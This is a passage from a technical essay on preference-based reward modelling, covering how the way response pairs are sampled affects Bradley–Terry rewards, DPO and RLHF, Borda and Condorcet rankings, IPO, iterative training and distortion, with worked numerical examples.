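The sum over the whole city appears in every $P(j\mid C)$, so it cancels. This leaves a logit model on the small set with a correction, $\log\pi(D\mid j)$, added to each score. The correction is defined as long as $D$ could have been drawn whichever of its options was chosen, a condition McFadden calls positive conditioning.

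If $\pi(D\mid j)$ is the same for every option $j$ in $D$, the correction cancels too. McFadden calls this uniform conditioning. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example with ten options, where the analyst keeps the chosen one and two of the other nine at random. Any given set of three then has probability 1/36, whichever member was chosen. Guevara also warns that people quote the theorem as if a subset of the options were always good enough, when in general the correction is needed.

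Pairs of independent draws meet the condition. In the example, the builders draw A and C together with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 20%, before anyone labels the pair, so the probability can't depend on which one wins. C then beats A in 16% of all records and A beats C in 4%, a ratio of 4. A different base distribution would change the number of such pairs, and so the precision of the estimate, but not the ratio.

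Suppose a labeller ranks one batch of A, B and C, picking the best according to the logit model and then the better of the remaining two. The builders can turn this ranking into pairs in several ways.

| How the builders make pairs | Odds that C is the chosen one in a pair of A and C |
|---|---|
| Two independent draws, labelled directly | 4 |
| Every pair from the ranking | 4 |
| Best of the batch against a random other | 4 |
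| Best of the batch against the worst | 8 |
| Two independent draws, then chosen and rejected responses shuffled across pairs | 3.65 |

Pairing the best response with a random other is one of McFadden's examples of uniform conditioning, because each of the others is equally likely to be picked, whichever response is best. Zephyr's rule therefore satisfies uniform conditioning, even though its rejected responses follow a different distribution from those in two-draw pairs.

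Pairing the best response with the worst does not meet this condition. C comes first with probability 4/7, and A then comes last with probability 2/3. A comes first with probability 1/7, and C then comes last with probability 1/3. The odds of C over A are therefore 8, and McFadden's correction of log 2 would bring them back to 4. Without the correction, the odds are 2.4 for B over A and 3.33 for C over B, which multiply to exactly 8. A Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 1 for A, 2.4 for B and 8 for C therefore fits these data perfectly, and checking its fit would not reveal that the strengths are wrong.

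Shuffling the pairings gives the pooled figure of 3.65, because each chosen response is then paired with a rejected response that lost to a different one. So the sampling scheme drops out only if the data still include which response beat which.

### What the fitted reward is in general

Prentice and Pyke, like McFadden, assume that a logit model is true and ask whether sampling distorts the estimate. Pukdee and colleagues instead ask what a Bradley–Terry fit estimates from the stored triples, whatever process produced them. Their central quantity, $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$, is the probability that $y$ is the chosen response, given that a record contains $y$ and $y'$. If $y$ beats $y'$ in 16% of all records and loses to it in 4%, $\omega$ is 16/(16 + 4), or 80%.

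Their first theorem covers data in which the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and the reward is $\log\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, as in noise-contrastive estimation with one independent negative. Two generators can therefore produce data that look like perfectly consistent preferences without a labeller.

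The theorem also has a rough converse, which is that whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, some pair of independent sources would have produced the same preferences. For the three responses, a rejected source that produces each a third of the time and a chosen source with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 would give the same $\omega$ as the labelled pairs. The triples' preferences alone therefore don't determine whether they came from a labeller's taste or from a difference between two writers.

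The second theorem rewrites the reward-model loss as

$$L_{\text{RM}}(r)=\text{constant}+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Here KL is the divergence between two win probabilities, $Z$ is the share of records whose two responses differ, and the average weights each compared pair by how often it occurs. Fitting a reward model therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences on the pairs compared in the dataset.

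If the network can express a reward function that reproduces every $\omega$, that function makes every term in the average zero, so the weights the sampling scheme puts on the terms don't matter. If it can't, the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the sampling scheme determines how much each pair's error counts. This happens when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, or when they do but the network is too limited to express the true rewards.

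### When authorship decides the label

The two theorems guarantee that the reward reproduces $\omega$, but $\omega$ may not be anybody's preference. In Olmo 3's Qwen pairs, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small model wrote every rejected one. If the two models answer independently, the first theorem applies exactly, and the ideal reward is the log ratio of a response's probability under the large model to its probability under the small one. This reward measures how strong the evidence is that the large model wrote the response.

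How bad this is depends on how else the writers differ. Suppose a strong model answers correctly 90% of the time and uses bullet points 80% of the time, a weak model answers correctly 60% of the time and uses bullet points 10% of the time, and the two traits are independent within each model. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the strong model wrote the response by (0.9/0.6)/(0.1/0.4), which is 6. Bullet points multiply them by (0.8/0.1)/(0.2/0.9), which is 36. The reward model would assign an 86% probability to a wrong answer with bullet points being preferred to a right answer without them, and more data of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

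Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar result in safety training. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts, changing only how they made the response pairs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In another, the model in training wrote all the candidates, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The method made little difference on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, the models trained on GPT-4o's responses gave harmful answers far more often than the models trained only on their own responses.

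When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen responses from rejected ones by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial marks of style, but they didn't identify the marks. The two versions also differ in how the responses were labelled, since no reward model checked that GPT-4o's answers were the safer ones. When the same kind of reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool written by several models, the results fell between those of the two versions, so mixing responses from different models seems to do some harm even when the labels reflect quality.

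*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that which model wrote a response can be a good preference label. It pairs responses from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with responses from the 1.5B model in the same family, always treating the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o gave comparable results, except on AlpacaEval 2. Applied to an OLMo 2 model, the same recipe worked as well as the developers' own preference data, which had required much stronger models to produce.

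These findings are compatible. Two models from one family probably share most of their stylistic habits, so the larger one differs mostly in competence. GPT-4o and a 7B model from another developer differ in many ways unrelated to safety. A log ratio of authorship is a useful reward to the extent that the authors differ mainly in quality.

### Edited responses

Dataset builders also make pairs by editing. Someone corrects a flawed answer and stores the correction as chosen, or damages a good answer and stores the damaged version as rejected. The two texts then share most of their words, so they are far from independent. Pukdee and colleagues cite this as a case where the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data.

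The model can be correct even when the chosen and rejected responses are dependent, as they are in ordinary labelled pairs. In the three-response example, C is chosen over A in 16% of records, whereas independent sources with the same overall frequencies would give 17%, yet the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. The theorem requires only that some independent sources could reproduce the preferences.

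Edits can form a cycle of preferences. Suppose one editor shortens answer A into B, a second makes B politer, giving C, and a third adds detail to C, giving A again. Every edit counts as an improvement, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, and no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Usually each text occurs in only one pair, so there are no cycles and separate scores for each text can always fit. But the edited version always wins, so the loss keeps falling however large the score difference grows. A network that shares what it learns across prompts will score texts by whatever the edited versions have in common, which may be the correction or the editor's style.

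### Responses that no comparison links

Comparisons determine the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of compared pairs connects the responses. Chess players, football teams and chatbots are compared often enough to form such chains. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The Arena had 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons, while ranking $N$ unrelated players takes at least on the order of $N\log N$.

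If each response's score could vary independently, such a dataset would determine almost nothing about the scores. Reward models work because they compute scores from features, so a comparison on one prompt carries information about others. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the reward this way, up to an added constant, if the reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features. Their proof replaces the chain of comparisons with the assumption that responses with similar features have similar rewards.

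The compared responses must also differ in each feature that affects the reward. Suppose the reward depends on correctness and length, and the dataset's builders match every pair for length. Unlimited data would then determine the weight on correctness but not the weight on length. Pukdee and colleagues measure this contrast with the connectivity degree. For two reward functions that the model could learn, they divide the average squared disagreement about compared pairs by the disagreement about the responses that matter at test time. The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of the two functions. A value of zero means that two such functions can agree on every compared pair and still rank new responses differently. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

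The sampling scheme can drop out of the loss formula and still determine what a reward model can learn from the data. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and the labels contain no errors, the rewards for a pair unlike any in the dataset will depend on how the network extrapolates.

### The missing zero point

Preference data identify only differences between rewards, so a developer can use a reward model to judge which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. This is the preference-data version of the lost intercept. It does no harm in RLHF, but it matters when a system has to decide whether to answer at all.

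*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes letting labellers reject all the responses on offer, a choice economists call an outside option. The paper sets the reward for this option to zero, so a response's reward becomes the log-odds of choosing that response over rejecting everything.

Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with rewards of 2 and 1 on the first prompt and −2 and −3 on the second. In ordinary comparisons, the better response wins 73% of the time on both prompts. With the outside option, labellers reject both responses 9% of the time on the first prompt and 84% of the time on the second.

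The difference shows up when a system generates many answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In Rho and Lee's experiments on film reviews, this method returned an unacceptable answer more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with one. Generating answers until one cleared a calibrated threshold, and returning nothing if none did, cut these failures by 70%. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already let labellers mark both responses as invalid, but its developers dropped those records.

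The sampling scheme matters again when labellers have the outside option of rejecting both responses. If they do so in 10% of records, a builder may be tempted to duplicate those records until all three outcomes are equally common. Following a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman, Rho and Lee show that this shifts every reward by the same amount, here −log 4.5, or about −1.5. A response that labellers prefer to rejection 73% of the time would then get a reward of −0.5 and fail the test. The ranking of responses would not change, and a builder who recorded the original proportions could subtract the shift, just as an epidemiologist who knows the sampling fractions can recover the intercept.

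The zero point also depends more on the logit model than a comparison of two responses does. Suppose a labeller is equally likely to accept or reject a response. The logit model predicts that showing two nearly identical copies of it will lower the rejection rate from one half to one third. But a labeller who dislikes one copy will dislike the other, so the rate should stay close to one half. McFadden raises the same problem with similar dwellings and develops a family of models that can treat close substitutes almost as one option. Rho and Lee consider the plain logit acceptable for their setting. This is reasonable when the candidates are varied, but less so when many are sampled from one model at a low temperature.

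### What DPO needs in addition

DPO inherits all of this, since its loss is the reward-model loss in another form. The usual claim is that it also ends at the same policy as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition on the reference policy. The best RLHF policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

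and their condition is that the right-hand side must be positive for every pair in the dataset. In words, the optimal policy must give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one.

A reference policy that strongly favours the worse response can violate this. Suppose it produces A 90% of the time and C 5% of the time, and C is four times as strong as A. At $\beta=1$, the best policy still produces A 4.5 times as often as C. Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO then optimise different objectives, because DPO rewards any improvement over the reference policy, even one that leaves the rejected response more likely than the preferred one.

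Their equations support a narrower conclusion. With unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry labeller, the DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability gap equals the reward difference. This is the equation above rearranged, so DPO also produces A 4.5 times as often as C. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum prefers the rejected response in these cases, and regard this as a proper trade-off against the KL penalty. The condition therefore separates cases where both methods put the chosen response first from cases where neither does. It is still a useful warning that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the model has come to prefer the chosen responses.

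For long texts, even that preference is an odd requirement. If a chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and the reference policy gives each extra token a probability of about 37%, the chosen response starts out $e^{50}$ times less probable. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 2 raises its relative probability by a factor of only $e^{20}$, so the condition fails just because the chosen response is longer.

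Yang and colleagues add a margin to the DPO loss to enforce the condition. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 28.9% to 32.6%. A margin also produces larger training updates from every pair, so the gain may have little to do with the condition.

Yang and colleagues make another assumption that matters more for sampling. They require the comparisons for each prompt to form a connected graph, so that matching gaps within pairs leads to matching whole policies. Suppose the reference policy is the usual base distribution and the dataset compares only A with C. At $\beta=1$, DPO then fixes the ratio of C to A at 1.6 and leaves B free. A policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.09 and 0.56 has exactly the same loss as one with 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16, while RLHF with the true rewards gives 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.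 This dataset meets the condition as they state it, because a single pair is connected. For the DPO and RLHF policies to agree, the graph must also include every response that the reference policy can produce, and no dataset of long answers is close to doing so.

In practice the network fills the gap, as it does for reward models, but that undermines the equivalence in another way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains that DPO's match between a policy and a single implied reward holds when the policy can set the probability of every response separately. A language model's parameters affect all responses at once, so it usually can't reproduce every reward difference exactly. DPO then finds the closest fit it can to the pairs in the dataset, weighted by how often each occurs, so the trained policy depends on the sampling scheme even if every labeller follows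 the Bradley–Terry model.

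## The view that the sampling scheme is part of what is learned

When no set of scores reproduces every preference, the closest Bradley–Terry fit depends on the sampling scheme. Munos and colleagues therefore regard a response's learned reward as an implicit comparison with the other responses in the training data. Their proof assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution $\mu$, that labels are unlimited, and that each response's reward can take any value.

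### The fitted reward and the win rate

Changing the reward of a response $y$ changes the expected log-likelihood of the labels at a rate proportional to

$$\mu(y)\Big[\,w(y)-\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=w(y).$$

The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for $y$ against a fresh draw from $\mu$, and the right-hand side is the true win rate. The fitted model matches each response's win rate against the sampler exactly, even though its predictions for individual match-ups can all be wrong. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher reward.

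When $\mu$ is uniform, this ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit follows this rule. With any other $\mu$, the fit follows a weighted version in which beating a common response earns more points than beating a rare one.

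Munos and colleagues' theorem follows from the same condition. If the best fit under $\mu$ predicts the wrong probability that $y$ beats $y'$, then making $y'$ more common among the candidates changes $y$'s true win rate and the win rate predicted from the old scores by different amounts. The old scores then no longer satisfy the condition. So whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, some other distribution over the same responses produces different reward differences.

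### A ranking that reverses

Suppose labellers prefer response 1 to response 2 in 55% of comparisons, response 2 to response 3 in 95%, and response 1 to response 3 in 55%. No Bradley–Terry model fits all three rates, because a model that fits the first two must have response 1 beat response 3 in about 96% of comparisons.

If the candidates are uniform, the win rates are 0.533, 0.633 and 0.333, so response 2 gets the highest reward. If the sampler produces the three responses with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the win rates are 0.5275, 0.5225 and 0.275, and response 1 gets the highest reward. The best-fitting scores imply these match-ups:

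| Match-up | True preference | Fit, uniform sampler | Fit, sampler (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 55% | 39% | 51% |
| 1 beats 3 | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| 2 beats 3 | 95% | 79% | 75% |

Response 1's win rate exceeds response 2's by $0.05-0.45\,\mu(3)$, so response 1 comes first only if response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the candidates. A developer could change which of the two comes first by dropping a weak model from the pool of writers, even if no labeller changed their mind about responses 1 and 2.

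*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. If a sampler supplied the candidates, red would come first only when green made up more than a fifth of them.

Blue and response 1 are *Condorcet winners*, meaning that each beats every other option head to head. The Borda count doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an existing option can also change the Borda winner. For language models, the copies could be many paraphrases of the same weak answer. The paper suggests that the training loss may partly explain why some models feel like a "safe average",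 because the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. It presents this as an interpretation, not a measured effect.

### How consistent labellers produce such data

These preferences can arise without confused labellers. Suppose response 1 is short, response 2 is long and accurate, and response 3 is long and contains an error. Every labeller scores response 2 above response 3 by 2.94 points, and so prefers it 95% of the time. The labellers disagree about length, so 55% of them score response 1 ten points above response 2 and 45% score it ten points below. Each labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the pooled preferences are 55% for response 1 over response 2, 55% for response 1 over response 3, and 95% for response 2 over response 3.

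The pooled preferences don't fit the model because an average of logistic curves isn't a logistic curve. Response 3's error matters a lot when the alternative is response 2, but hardly at all to someone choosing between long and short responses.

Pooling people's preferences can also produce a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three people with the rankings 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. If candidates are sampled uniformly, all three responses get the same reward. If response 2 makes up 60% of the candidates and the others 20% each, response 1 gets the highest reward because it beats the most common response.

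The problem can also arise without cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes preferences for which some reward can rank the responses correctly from the smaller class that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce. The short-and-long example belongs to the first class but not the second.

### Win rate as the right target

If the fitted reward ranks responses by win rate, one option is to accept win rate as the goal. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only way to evaluate a model from preference data alone, provided the evaluation meets two conditions. First, for a single prompt, response and opponent, the score must rise with the probability that labellers prefer the response. Second, the score for a mixture must be the weighted average of the scores of its parts. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and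 another 30%, its score must be 70% of the first answer's score plus 30% of the second's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The first condition fixes the evaluation for every single match-up, and the second extends it to everything else. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim q}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of opponents, which they call the anchor, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

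On this view, we should expect a reward to depend on the sampler, because a win rate is always measured against some opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of anchor and of $h$ does not affect the best unregularised policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Otherwise both matter. In the short-and-long example, with anchor probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, response 1 has the higher ordinary win rate. If $h$ turns each probability into log-odds, response 2 scores higher, because its 95% chance of beating response 3 then counts for much more.

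Under this argument, the developer has to choose both $h$ and the opponent. Training a reward model sets the opponent implicitly, because the model ranks responses by how well they do against those of whichever models wrote the training data. If the developer wants to beat a competitor's current model, old responses from weak models are the wrong opponents.

Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. The loss is computed only on the response pairs in the dataset, so training can improve how the model ranks the two responses in a pair while making it more likely to write a third, worse response that isn't in the dataset.

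### Identity preference optimization

*Identity preference optimization* (IPO) makes the win rate an explicit target. It replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability of beating a draw from $\mu$, and keeps the KL penalty. Its solution, which Chen and colleagues analyse, is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,w(y)/\beta}.$$

The sampler affects the IPO policy only through the win rate. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the policy produces response 1 of the short-and-long example 26% of the time if the candidates were sampled uniformly, and 49% if they were sampled with probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Response 2 falls from 71% to 47%.

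Chen and colleagues prove that a fixed sampler that gives every response some probability cannot always put the Condorcet winner first. In a version of the example, response 1 beats both others with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and response 2 beats response 3 almost every time. Response 2 then has a higher win rate than response 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about half of $\mu(3)$, the probability of sampling response 3. However rare response 3 is, a small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore puts response 2 above response 1, the Condorcet winner.

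A sampler chosen to suit the preferences can do better. For any preferences with a Condorcet winner, there is a sampler under which the learned reward ranks that winner first, and Chen and colleagues construct one by sampling preferred responses more often. But even when the majority preferences form a consistent order, in some cases no sampler recovers the full order, and in others changing the sampler can move the best response to any position except last. The developer also has to know something about the preferences before choosing the sampler, and Chen and colleagues leave the method for doing so to future work.

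Under *strong transitivity*, changing the mixture of opponents cannot reverse the order of responses. If response $i$ is better than $j$, and $j$ is better than $k$, this condition requires $i$ to beat $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. A better response therefore does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, and so against any mixture of opponents. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, as do many other models based on hidden scores. The short-and-long example violates it because response 1 beats response 3 only 55% of the time, while response 2 beats response 3 95% of the time.

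The sampler still affects the size of the gaps. Take an excellent, a good and a poor answer with Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −5. Both of the better answers beat the poor one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish them. If the poor answer makes up 80% of the candidates and the others 10% each, the win rates of the top two differ by 0.05, and IPO at $\beta=0.1$ makes the excellent answer 1.6 times as likely as the good one, relative to the reference policy. If the poor answer makes up 20% and the others 40% each, the difference is 0.19 and the factor is 6.4.

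Chen and colleagues prove that moving the sampler towards better responses widens the score gap between two responses if the better one's advantage appears mainly in comparisons with strong responses. With unlimited data, DPO avoids this effect when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because it recovers the true score differences, but they find that its scores depend on the sampler in a similar way when the model fails.

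### Repeated rounds

Many developers now collect new pairs from the latest model, train on them, and repeat. The trained policy then influences the next sampler and sometimes the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe each round with three numbers. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of candidates that the current policy generates, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, $\alpha$, measures how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that the developer replaces every round. The third, $\eta=1/\beta$, is the strength of the update.

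Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and both the fixed source and the original reference policy are uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point, but it is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

If each response beats the next 70% of the time, the reference is fixed and $\beta=0.1$, sampling all candidates from the current policy gives a value of 1.33, so the policy keeps oscillating. Whenever one response becomes common, training favours the response that beats it, which then becomes common. If only half the candidates come from the current policy, the value is 0.33, and another theorem in the paper guarantees that the policy settles.

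Under a strict form of strong transitivity, the policy may collapse onto one response. If $\alpha=1$, each round adds to the best response's advantage and nothing pulls the policy back, so that response's probability approaches 100%. If $\alpha<1$, the original reference policy limits how far the policy moves, but the effect of a constant win-rate gap still grows to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its one-round effect, or ten times for $\alpha=0.9$. Collapse is harmless when a question has one correct answer, but for requests such as writing a poem, it removes variety that users may value.

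To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they converted the score difference on one randomly chosen attribute into a preference probability. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and ran 3,000 rounds on each. On average, oscillations grew with $\alpha$ and with $\eta\lambda$ in the cyclic cases, and variety fell almost to zero in the strongly transitive ones.

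These simulations use four-by-four tables of preferences, without a language model. They support the claim that the formulas apply beyond a single hand-picked cycle, but they don't show how often labellers produce cycles, because switching attributes from pair to pair can create a cycle of preferences that no group of people holds.

### Lost average utility

A change in ranking matters only if it leaves people worse off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. A larger $\kappa$ means that users more reliably choose the response they like better. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the best average utility any policy could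 achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

Some loss is unavoidable because pairwise labels understate strong preferences. At $\kappa=4.6$, a user whose utilities for two responses differ by 1, the maximum, chooses the preferred response 99% of the time, which is 49 points above an even 50%. A hundred users with a difference of 0.01 each have the same total stake, but their shifts from 50% add up to 115 points. A large group that hardly cares can therefore outweigh a small group that cares a lot.

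If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.34 at $\kappa=4.6$. Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion by the square of this number, about 5.5.

A KL limit makes the worst case much worse when the sampler differs from the reference policy. The proof uses three responses, X, Y and Z. Suppose 96% of users give Z a utility of 1, X a utility of 0.22 and Y a utility of 0. The other 4% give Y a utility of 1 and the others 0. X's average utility is then 0.21 and Y's is 0.04. At $\kappa=4.6$, however, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z only 4.6% of the time, because the 4% nearly always prefer Y to Z. Y therefore gets a higher reward than X if Z makes up more than about 98.2% of the candidates.

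This does no harm if the policy can move to Z, which has the highest reward and the highest utility. But if the reference policy produces almost only X and Y, the KL limit keeps the policy away from Z while allowing it to move from X to Y. RLHF then selects Y and loses about four-fifths of the utility it could have had. The worst-case loss of this kind grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

Even that limit disappears when the dataset's builders don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Each response then faces its own mix of opponents, and the fitted scores no longer have to follow the Borda count. In the short-and-long example, suppose the dataset compares response 3 with each of the others but never compares 1 with 2. The fitted scores then imply that response 2 beats response 1 94% of the time, although it actually loses 55% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that with correlated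 pairs, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any given $\kappa$. They see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues propose, avoids this problem in theory. It trains a preference model that takes both responses as input, so it doesn't compress preferences into one score per response. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the short-and-long example, that policy always gives response 1, whatever the sampler. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable amount, with or without a KL limit. But the guarantee assumes that the preference model is accurate for every pair, and the dataset provides little evidence about pairs it rarely or never includes.

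Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF performs when the sampler and the reference policy match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When they don't match, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This fits the example above, in which the reference policy almost never writes a response that makes up more than 98% of the candidates. This worst case is therefore of little concern to developers who sample from the model they are about to train, but more of a concern to those who reuse pairs from other models.

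### Preferences that labellers fail to notice

A divided population is only one explanation for the 55%, 55% and 95% in the example. Suppose instead that everyone would agree, after careful thought, on rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Response 2 contains a subtle mistake that most labellers overlook, and response 3 is obviously incoherent next to response 2. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models such labels as

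$$\text{log-odds of preferring } y \text{ to } y' \;=\; d+k\,\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

where $k$ is the attention that labellers give to the relevant difference and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first response or a familiar format. Both can vary from pair to pair. Attention of 0.20 for responses 1 and 2, 0.10 for 1 and 3, and 2.94 for 2 and 3 reproduces the example's percentages with no defaults.

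Which response is better can depend on which of these two explanations is right. If labellers overlook a mistake, response 1 is better for everyone. If they disagree about length, the better response depends on how strongly each side feels. When both sides prefer their choice by 10 points, response 1 has the higher average reward by 1 point. If the 45% who dislike short answers do so by 20 points instead, response 2 is ahead by 3.5 points, yet the pooled percentages stay the same to the nearest whole number.

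Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults makes them fit the observed preferences exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that put each compared pair in the right order fit the data, because attention levels can adjust for the size of the difference. A 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that nobody noticed how they differ, and more labels of the same kind can't show which is true.

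Even if we knew the attention level $k$, we would need more labels when attention is low. The number needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with $1/k^2$, so halving attention quadruples it, and at zero attention no number is enough. Xing therefore recommends helping labellers notice important differences before collecting more labels, and suggests that response times could provide some of the missing information.

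### How far real preferences depart from the model

Real preferences may be close enough to the Bradley–Terry model for these effects to be small. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. They rejected it on all eight. But with enough data, a test can reject a model over even a tiny departure, so they also measured how well different methods predicted the next result. On Chatbot Arena, Elo, which updates a Bradley–Terry fit after each result, had an average loss of 0.6607. A method that can also represent cycles scored 0.6611, and one that tracks every pair separately scored 0.6619. Always giving each side a 50% chance would score 0.693.

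In most of the other datasets, each player meets few opponents, which favours simple methods because they have less to estimate. That explanation doesn't fit Chatbot Arena well, where comparisons are plentiful. The cycles there are probably just small.

Xing reaches a similar estimate with a smaller set of Arena votes. In 15,001 decisive votes among 32 models, cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The best single-score model lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. The excess over noise was largest for coding prompts, where labellers may need more attention to judge an answer. Xing cautions that pooling different prompts and voters could also create cycles.

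Both studies compare models averaged over many prompts, while a reward model has to compare individual answers to the same prompt. Averaging can hide disagreements, since a model that writes short answers to some requests and long ones to others may look consistent overall. The Arena results are therefore only indirect evidence about reward models.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) also offer a theoretical defence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, showing that RLHF respects majority preferences and chooses Condorcet winners under conditions they consider mild. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the key assumption as one evaluator per comparison. With one label per pair, the recorded win rate for each pair is either 0 or 1. If the labels contain no cycle, a response that beats another also beats everything the other beats, so it has the higher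 win rate under any sampler. Most datasets have one label per pair, but the "majority" for a pair is then a single person. A network that shares what it learns across similar prompts still averages over people who disagree.

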